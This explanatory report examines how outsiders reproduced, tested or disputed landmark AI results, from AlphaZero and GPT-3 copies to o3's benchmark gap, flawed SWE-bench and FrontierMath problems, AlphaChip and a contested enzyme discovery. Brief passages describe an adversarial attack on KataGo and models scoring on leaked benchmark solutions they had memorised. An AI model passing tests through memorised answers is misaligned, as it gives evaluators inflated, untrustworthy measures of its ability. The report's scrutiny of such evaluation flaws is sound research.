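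Company research has shrunk as a share of conference papers since about 2020. The share of papers with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Both measures show a decline at about the same time, so it is probably real.

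Companies can lose share without publishing less. Klinger and colleagues found that the 15 most active companies began to lose share on arXiv in 2019, but only because everyone else's output was growing faster. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies are moving away from conferences because they can now get attention more quickly and cheaply through preprints and their own websites. Their data are consistent with this but don't include the website reports that would confirm it.

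The kind of work companies publish may have changed more than the amount. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers companies still present at conferences may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, these papers are becoming a poorer guide to the work behind the companies' flagship models.

Citation counts understate the influence of laboratories that don't publish reports, but secrecy also reduces that influence. Other researchers can respond to the news that a model works, as they may have done after o1, but they can't adopt a training method that its developer hasn't described. A secretive laboratory therefore gets fewer citations partly because it gives other researchers less to use.

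## Which landmark results have outsiders reproduced?

When a laboratory keeps its code or training method private, other researchers can try to reproduce the result. If they succeed, nobody has to take the laboratory's word for it. The time and computing power they need also give some idea of how far ahead the laboratory was.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and matching

People use the word "reproduction" loosely for rerunning a system, rebuilding it and matching its score, which prove different things.

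Rerunning a result means repeating the test with the developer's released code or model. If the score comes out the same, the developer reported it correctly. But a rerun also repeats any flaw in the original. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, the model would get the same inflated score again. A rerun is almost no evidence about the pace of progress, because it can take an afternoon even if the original work took years.

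Rebuilding means writing new code from the published description and training a new system. If that works, the description was good enough and the result came from the method rather than from luck or an unmentioned trick. The delay and cost of rebuilding show how hard it was for others to catch up. Failure is harder to interpret, because the original result may be wrong, the description may be incomplete, or the rebuilders may have made a mistake.

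Matching a result means reaching the same score by a different method. This doesn't test the original result, since a second team could score 90% even if the first had miscounted. But it does show that the ability didn't depend on one laboratory's discovery.

Many projects mix these. A team may follow a paper closely, guess the settings it leaves out and improve a few things.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

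After AlphaGo's matches against professionals, many Go players wanted a similar program to study their own games. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, describes how players, unable to use DeepMind's system, went from discussing it to building their own. DeepMind published papers on AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and AlphaZero in December, but didn't release the code or the trained networks.

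The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote Leela Zero, a program based on the AlphaGo Zero paper, within a week of the paper's publication. On 24 October, Isla (2017) asked members of a Go forum in *Leela-zero project* whether they wanted to take part. According to the project page, Leela Zero is a "fairly faithful reimplementation", but it is of little use without a trained network, and recreating DeepMind's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware.

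*Zero performance*, a post on a computer Go mailing list, estimates that an ordinary computer would need about 1,700 years to replay the games DeepMind's system learned from. The system had played 29 million games against itself. At about 200 moves per game, that is 5.8 billion moves, each taking around nine seconds. The writer had first estimated seven years, based on the 64 GPUs mentioned in the paper, and couldn't find out how much hardware had generated the games. The writer guessed that ten volunteers might join, or 80 with luck, but even 80 would have needed about 21 years.

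Leela Zero became practical partly because it started with small networks, which play faster, and enlarged them later. By early 2019, volunteers' computers had trained it to play better than any human. It also learned from games played by Facebook's ELF OpenGo, so it wasn't an entirely independent reproduction of AlphaGo Zero.

*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Facebook trained the main network on 2,000 GPUs for 16 days. An earlier version, from April 2018, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 Go players, who had no time limit. That version came about four months after the AlphaZero paper.

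Facebook's team couldn't reproduce this earlier version either, because they had changed the code while it was training. The version they could describe fully never played the professionals. They inferred that it was superhuman because it won 60% of its games against the earlier version, which had played them.

The rebuild also shows how much a missing detail can matter. DeepMind hadn't given the value of a setting called virtual loss, which keeps parallel searches from all examining the same move. Tian and colleagues set it to 1. When they tried 0.1, the program won 22% of its games against the version using 1. They also had to choose several other settings themselves, including the one that balances promising moves against moves the program has rarely tried.

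Nobody outside DeepMind could play the copies against the original to see how close they came. In the AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but outsiders could repeat that match only with their own programs. Tian and colleagues therefore claimed only that their network was "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size, and DeepMind also had a larger AlphaGo Zero network.

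KataGo, by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, is closer to matching AlphaZero's result than to rebuilding the system. It learns by playing itself, as AlphaZero does, but Wu changed the training and gave the network some extra information about Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo.

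Wu tested his changes by removing them one at a time in shorter training runs. Each change made training 1.25 to 1.65 times as fast, and together they made it about nine times as fast. The rest of the roughly 50-fold saving is harder to explain, but Wu suspects that some changes help more in longer runs and that differences in engineering contributed. Go-specific information accounted for only a 1.55-fold speed-up, so most of the measured improvement might carry over to other problems.

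The open copies let researchers examine such programs for weaknesses. Tian and colleagues found that their program never fully mastered "ladders", a simple capturing sequence that human beginners learn early. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, chosen because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. By then, KataGo's latest networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as Wu's 19-day run. Reaching superhuman strength therefore took much less compute than training the strongest version.

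### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon began selling access to it, but kept the trained model private. Meta released OPT-175B, a copy of about the same size, in May 2022. BLOOM followed in July. More than a thousand researchers worked on BLOOM, using a French public supercomputer, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the project.

In the data behind its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI puts training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 4.3 × 10²³ for OPT-175B and 3.7 × 10²³ for BLOOM, the latter two being the copies. The difference between GPT-3 and OPT may come mostly from how Epoch AI estimated each figure, but two years of progress had clearly not greatly reduced the computation needed to train this kind of model. Meta used 992 GPUs for about two months to train OPT-175B. It also published its engineers' logbook, which recorded hardware failures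 and sudden deteriorations in training. The team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times.

OPT-175B came close to GPT-3's average score on a set of language tasks when prompts included no worked examples. It did somewhat worse than GPT-3 when prompts included a few, which matters because GPT-3 had become famous for learning from examples. BLOOM's developers instead aimed for a model that could write in 46 languages. They reported that in English it roughly matched the original GPT-3 but trailed OPT.

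Neither team had OpenAI's training data, so both rebuilt the design rather than making an exact copy. They showed that a large network trained on a lot of text would acquire abilities like GPT-3's even if the text was different. Other companies had shown much the same without releasing their models. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, began selling access to a 178-billion-parameter model in August 2021.

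### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind was much more open about AlphaFold 2. In July 2021 it published a detailed paper, the trained model and the code for running it, so any biologist with suitable hardware could run it on new proteins and check its predictions. It didn't release the training code, so outsiders couldn't easily find out which parts of the method produced those predictions.

A group that included Columbia University's Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote the training code missing from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 release and trained a new model, OpenFold, from scratch. They released OpenFold and its training data in June 2022, 11 months after DeepMind's paper. It was practically as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Training took tens of thousands of GPU-hours, which a well-funded academic project with company partners could afford.

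With the training code, the group could run experiments on the method itself that weren't possible by rerunning the released AlphaFold 2 model. In one, they found that about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual training set, were enough to get close to the full set's accuracy early in training.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, a leading group in the field, had already come close to AlphaFold 2 by a partly different method. DeepMind had presented AlphaFold 2 at a protein prediction contest in late 2020, before publishing the details, and the laboratory needed only the general ideas from that presentation to build RoseTTAFold. The RoseTTAFold paper came out about seven months later, on the same day as DeepMind's. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but closed much of the gap between it and earlier programs.

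### o1 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI had not published a full description of o1, so nobody could rebuild the model from one. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users. It is therefore unclear whether DeepSeek used the same method as OpenAI when it matched o1.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 arrived four months after a preview of o1. The closest comparison in Epoch AI's data is between the full version of o1, from December 2024, and an updated R1 from May 2025. They scored 142.8 and 142.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

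OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data contained some text written by those models. If OpenAI's models contributed much to R1's performance, R1 is weaker evidence that another laboratory could have reached that level alone.

R1 was easier to rebuild than o1 because DeepSeek described its method and released the trained model, though not the training code or data. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied the basic idea in a project called TinyZero. Their small model learned to solve a number puzzle by trial and error for less than $30. Hugging Face began an open project to reconstruct the missing data and code.

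ByteDance and Tsinghua University made a more exact comparison in March 2025. DeepSeek had also applied its method to a smaller open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and reported a score of 47% on AIME, a mathematics contest for US school students. When the ByteDance and Tsinghua team followed DeepSeek's description, they got 30%. They then changed several parts of the training procedure and reached 50% with half as many training steps. They published the changes, the code and the data under the name DAPO.

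These projects reproduced the method on small models, not R1 at its full size. Something other than the method may also explain some of their gains. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found in 2025 that one of Alibaba's Qwen mathematics models improved greatly even when they rewarded its answers at random. The training may have drawn out abilities the model already had, so success with a Qwen model is weaker evidence for the method than success with several unrelated models.

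### The four cases compared

The delays below run from the original's publication or first release. The compute figures for AlphaZero and the programs based on it come from Wu, and those for language models from Epoch AI. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, so TPU-years and GPU-years aren't directly comparable.

| Original | Reproduction | Delay | Compute (original → reproduction) | Released with the original | How close |
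|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Leela Zero | Under 16 months to superhuman play | Unknown → unknown (volunteers' computers) | Paper | Superhuman |
| AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo | 4 months (early version) | 41 TPU-years → 74 GPU-years (main version) | Paper | Early version won 20–0 against professionals |
| AlphaZero | KataGo | Under 2 years | 41 TPU-years → 1.4 GPU-years | Paper | Stronger than ELF OpenGo |
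| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 23 months | 3.1 × 10²³ → 4.3 × 10²³ operations | Paper, paid access | Close, but weaker with worked examples |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 25 months | 3.1 × 10²³ → 3.7 × 10²³ operations | Paper, paid access | Roughly level in English |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 11 months | 128 TPU cores for about 11 days → tens of thousands of GPU-hours | Paper, trained model, code to run it | Practically equal |
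| o1 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | Unknown → about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (May 2025 version) | Paid access | About level in mathematics and science |
| DeepSeek R1 | DAPO | 2 months | Not comparable (smaller model) | Paper, trained model | 50% against 47% with the same smaller model |

### What a delay says about the first laboratory's lead

A quick, cheap reproduction suggests that the method spreads easily and that the first laboratory's lead was short. The landmark's date is then a fair guide to when the whole field reached that level. R1 and its small copies are an example. If nobody else can match a result for years, it mainly shows what one laboratory can do.

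Outsiders may be slow to reproduce a result because they lack money or because they lack information, and the way an attempt went can help show which. Meta followed a published design, used about as much compute as OpenAI and got a similar model, so the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was probably the cost of a large training run. The DAPO team had enough compute to train its model, but its first attempt scored 17 points too low, which suggests it was missing details. Leela Zero's volunteers lacked both money and information.

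The delay before an open copy appears can exaggerate the first laboratory's lead, because rivals may reach the same level sooner without releasing their models. OPT, an open copy of GPT-3, came out 23 months after the original, but AI21 had a comparable model after 15. The delay also depends on when someone wants to make a copy, and a company that already has a good model of its own gains little from reproducing an older one and giving it away.

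The delay before outsiders reproduce a result can also make the original developer's lead look too short. People rebuilding a system know that the goal is possible, and often roughly how to reach it, so they avoid many failed experiments. Baker's team might have taken much longer without DeepMind's presentation. Similarly, a laboratory took four months to match o1 after seeing it, but OpenAI's lead in September 2024 may have been longer.

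Teams that fail to reproduce a result often publish nothing, so a list of successful reproductions makes landmark results look easier to reproduce than they are.

### A paper that outsiders couldn't reproduce

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a study in *Nature* of an AI system that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images. They compared the system's results with the decisions doctors had made in ordinary screening. On images from the United States, the system's rate of false alarms was 5.7 percentage points lower than the doctors', and its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 points lower. On British images, the rates were 1.2 and 2.7 points lower.

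That October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues argued in the same journal that nobody could check these results. Google hadn't released its code or the trained model, and its description left out settings needed to train the networks, such as how quickly they adjusted to new examples. Researchers could apply for access to the British images but not to the American ones. The critics accepted that privacy can prevent a hospital from sharing images, but said this was no reason to withhold the code. They thought the study had much less scientific value without it.

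McKinney and colleagues published more of the missing settings with their reply. They said that much of the code depended on Google's internal systems and would be of little use elsewhere, and that the most important components were already available as open-source software. They also argued that their system could count as a medical device and people might use a released version on patients without proper testing or supervision. They had also agreed to protect the patients' data.

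The concern about patients is reasonable, but it applies more to the trained model than to the training code. The critics could have answered some of their questions by reading even poorly organised code. But without the American images, they could not have used it to confirm the larger of the two improvements. A model rebuilt from the code and trained on other hospitals' images might score lower simply because the patients or machines were different.

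Results from other systems have since made it more believable that AI can help with screening. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, doctors using a commercial AI system found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.1 in the group without it, and had 44% fewer X-ray readings to do. Because the trial used another company's system in a different way, its results can't confirm Google's figures.

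### Testing closed models from outside

Few people try to rebuild the flagship models of 2026, because the developers publish too little and the training runs cost too much. Outside testing has partly replaced reproduction. Anyone can pay to query most of these models, and developers give some testers access before release. For example, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra let readers separate the effect of the model from that of its harness.

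Testing a developer's model is a form of rerunning, so it can confirm what the model does but not how the developer achieved it. Testers usually can't search the training data for the test questions. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the test. Early access may last only a few days, and the version on sale may refuse requests that the early one accepted.

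Testers also have difficulty keeping their questions secret, because testing a closed model normally requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. With an open-weight model, testers can choose another company to run it and ask that company to store nothing. *How far behind are open models* warns that these companies sometimes run the models badly, which makes them look worse than they are.

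### The lag of open-weight models

Another substitute for reproduction is to measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. It calculated this as follows:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. It looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open one.
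3. It counted the days between the two dates, and averaged the results.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the uncertainty in both scores is large enough that K2.6 may have been just as good.

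The average score gap was eight points. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, the best models would take nearly seven months to gain that much, which fits the stricter standard better than the generous one.

Other measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from a few months to more than a year. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Earlier open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level.

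Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the frontier may be further ahead than public comparisons show.

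A short lag also doesn't prove that open developers found the methods independently. They can train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. When they do, the lag partly measures how quickly others can learn from a model once it is on sale, which still helps predict how soon an ability will be widely available.

### Machine-checked proofs

Outsiders can check a proof without the model, as with the counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Traditionally, experts read the proof. OpenAI tried this in February 2026 with ten research problems set by mathematicians, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Expert review is slow, and few experts are suited to any one problem.

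Proof assistants such as Lean can do much of the checking. Once a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and the theorems already established. The test is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

In August 2026, OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs in Lean for ten long-standing problems that an early version of Astra had worked on, and anyone can download the proofs (Quartz, 2026). Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, but these proofs never use it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from another unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). TNW reports that OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

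A kernel check doesn't show whether the formal theorem matches the manuscript's claim. If a manuscript claimed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version said only that some even number is, Lean would accept a trivial proof of the formal version. People therefore still have to compare the two versions. For the August release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this means reading 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. It adds that AI agents had reviewed the release but peer review had not begun. Comparing the statements for 722 manuscripts is still a large job.

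Outsiders also learn little about how the model found a proof by verifying it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the formal proofs. Outsiders can't test this division of labour by giving the same problems to the same model. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had also not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. A model that solves ten problems out of 12 is far more capable than one that solves ten out of 1,000, but the published proofs could be identical.

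## What happens when a landmark claim is corrected or disputed?

A proof can remain valid even if people later change their minds about how much credit the model deserves for it. Other landmark claims also change after launch. The company may release a different system from the one it announced, or the benchmark may turn out to be faulty. The comparison may be unfair, as when OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with an older model's score from a different harness. Other researchers may say they made the discovery first. Some corrections make the model look better.

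### o3: the released model was not the one tested

OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until the following April. Before the presentation, ARC Prize tested a preview on ARC-AGI-1, its original set of puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize later estimated that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560, while paying a person to do a puzzle would cost about $5.

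Earlier that year, OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

The released model did much worse. The FrontierMath scores below come from OpenAI in December and Epoch AI in April.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (6 samples), 87.5% (1,024 samples) | 41% (low reasoning), 53% (medium reasoning) |
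| FrontierMath | Over 25% of 180 problems | About 10% of 290 problems |

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI had adapted the released model for chat and other products, and users couldn't run it with as much computing power as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each difference contributed to the drop in score.

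Missing answers explain little of the gap. At medium reasoning, the released model answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, its score would have risen only to 60%. At high reasoning, it answered just 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Although that figure looks close to the preview's, ARC Prize left it off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first.

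On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used a better harness, it may have used more computing power, and it ran a different set of problems. The different problems probably don't explain the gap on their own. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 right answers. If the larger set of 290 kept the earlier problems, those answers alone would give a score of 12% to 16%, depending on how many of the 45 problems Epoch AI had since made public. To score only 10% on the larger set, the preview would have had to miss some problems it had solved before, even if it solved none of the new ones.

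People remembered the 25% score, but OpenAI had disclosed some of the conditions behind it. In December its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". The company's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's later finding, according to a report carried by BusinessGhana.

A similar gap had already appeared with o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* attributed that score to OpenAI's skill at getting the most out of its models. But it expressed doubt that the same techniques would help much on a set of ninth-grade competition problems, where the models seemed to go in circles.

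OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark also raised doubts about OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned of OpenAI's involvement only after the o3 announcement. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal." A company with access to problems can tune a model to them, but access alone doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

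The correction reduced the size of the advance without removing it. No earlier model had solved more than about 2% of FrontierMath, and 53% on ARC-AGI-1 was still ten times GPT-4o's score. OpenAI also released o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in the same week as o3. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that o4-mini scored between 15% and 19% on FrontierMath. People who had concluded in December that such scores were possible at great expense had little to revise, but those who expected to buy a model with those scores in the spring were wrong.

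### Faulty coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Its solution counts as correct only if it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed those that seemed unfair.

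Many unfair problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked for fixes to three.

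These faults made models look worse than they were. If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score was 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a ceiling of 83.6%, that was more than two-thirds of the possible gain, even though it looked like a slowdown.

OpenAI also found that models' scores were inflated because the problems and their solutions were public, and models had seen some of them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning mentioned remembering a detail from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems added 6.2 percentage points to its score, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months.

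To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced a hidden solution or exact details of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated a problem's text and the original fix when given little more than the problem's identification number. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but the test did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

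The audit gives no corrected score. It mainly covered problems that models failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because leaked solutions can make competitors' models look better. Still, OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, including one from its own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public problems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to that benchmark, expecting "a clearer signal" (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months after its release in September 2025.

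OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 problems to be broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken overall. If broken problems were always impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model did, so it must have passed many of them. Some had weak tests that accepted incomplete solutions. On others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code.

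### Errors in FrontierMath

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350.

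| Benchmark | Problems | Faulty problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | At least 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |

The reviewers searched in different ways, so the shares don't fairly rank the three benchmarks. The share for SWE-bench Verified is a minimum, because OpenAI audited only 138 of its problems.

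Corrections had a clearer effect on FrontierMath scores than on the coding tests. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied (2026) likewise concludes that the correction "did not change who was winning". A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so fixing it usually raises a strong model's score. In an earlier case, several models had correctly solved a public problem as written, but Epoch AI expected a different answer because it had made a mistake in the wording.

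The audit raised confidence in what the models could do and lowered confidence in the old scores. It also affects claims about the models' limits. Epoch AI had estimated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. They probably could not solve some of the rest because the questions or reference answers were wrong.

The correction can also distort a trend. Someone who compares a 2025 score on the old problems with a late 2026 score on the new ones will count Epoch AI's repairs as AI progress. To avoid this, they would have to retest the older models on the corrected set. o3's scores of 25% and 10% both came from the faulty version, so either might have been higher on correct problems.

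### Google's chip-placement program

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They claimed that an AI program could arrange the parts of a computer chip in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts, who often needed months. Google said it had used the method for its next generation of TPUs, its AI chips. The result attracted attention partly because it suggested that AI could speed up its own development by designing better hardware.

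A chip contains large blocks, called macros, that mostly hold memory, as well as a huge number of small logic components. Google's program placed the macros one at a time on a grid. Another method then placed the small components, and the program received a score:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and a and b are their weights. The program used this estimate because finishing and measuring a real layout takes much longer. It used reinforcement learning and trained on earlier chips before it started on a new one.

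The dispute is about whether Google compared this program with good enough alternatives. In 2022 another group at Google, led by Satrajit Chatterjee, argued in a paper that simulated annealing, a much older method, could do better. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it, and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it didn't meet the company's standards.

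Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran an outside test of Google's program in 2023. Kahng had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* when the original paper came out, but he later retracted the commentary. His group used the code that Google had released, rebuilt some missing parts and compared the program with simulated annealing, commercial software and human designers. Simulated annealing got better scores in most of their tests, and the commercial software usually produced shorter wiring. They also found that a better score often did not predict a better finished chip.

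Google replied in 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed*, by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean. They mainly objected that the San Diego group had not let the program practise on other chips first, although learning from experience was central to the method. The group had also used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, half as many GPUs, and test chips with older manufacturing technology than Google's.

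The first objection, that the San Diego group skipped pretraining, is serious, but Google's own documentation weakens it. According to that documentation, a program trained from scratch did about as well on one public test chip as the pretrained version in the paper. The San Diego group had no data to repeat the pretraining and could reasonably take this as permission to skip it. The objection about computing power is stronger, because a learning program that stops training early may look worse than it is.

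*Nature* warned readers in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper's claims. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum. Google also released a version of the program already trained on 20 blocks from its TPUs. Google named the method AlphaChip and says it has helped design several generations of TPUs. The San Diego group remained critical in an updated assessment in 2025, which used a stronger version of simulated annealing and more modern test designs.

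The paper has not been retracted, and no outside group has confirmed its main comparison on Google's chips, whose designs are secret. Outsiders faced a similar obstacle with Google's breast-cancer study because they couldn't get the American images. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the program is useful, but weaker evidence that AI had overtaken the best existing methods in 2021, because a useful program could still lose to simulated annealing when both have the same time and hardware. To settle whether AI had overtaken those methods, both sides would have to agree on public chip designs, training data and a computing budget before running the programs.

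### Who discovered Anthropic's enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Next to the enzyme's gene is a series of short repeated DNA sequences, arranged similarly to those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the finding as Claude's, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

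About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed repeats and filed a report, which Anthropic's scientists followed up in the laboratory. The scientists still don't know what the enzyme system does.

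Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had found the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had consulted for filed a patent that included them. His group had not yet published its work but had discussed it with Claude and uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript. *New York Times* journalists reviewed messages and other records of this work for a report carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

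Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The company accepts that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains, and claims only to have discovered the repeats and their connection to the enzyme. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier.

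Priority is the easiest part of the dispute to judge. The patent filing and the group's records support Mestre's claim to earlier work, and another scientist, Seth Shipman, told the *New York Times* that many people in the field knew about these systems. But a result can be new to the published literature even if a few specialists already know about it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

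It is much less certain whether Mestre's work influenced Claude. He points out that Claude analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had used, but those data were public, and a good researcher looking at these viruses might well choose them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't demonstrate that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He now thinks it more likely that human knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than the announcement suggested.

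The possibility that Claude drew on Mestre's information matters more for judging AI progress than who was first. If Claude found the system without that information, it independently repeated part of a specialist's discovery, which would still be impressive. If its instructions pointed towards the right enzymes, the agents deserve less credit. Anthropic's scientists gave them five example enzymes but didn't publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior experts. The full instructions and the agents' logs would show much of what those experts contributed, but only an examination of the training data could rule out a leak.

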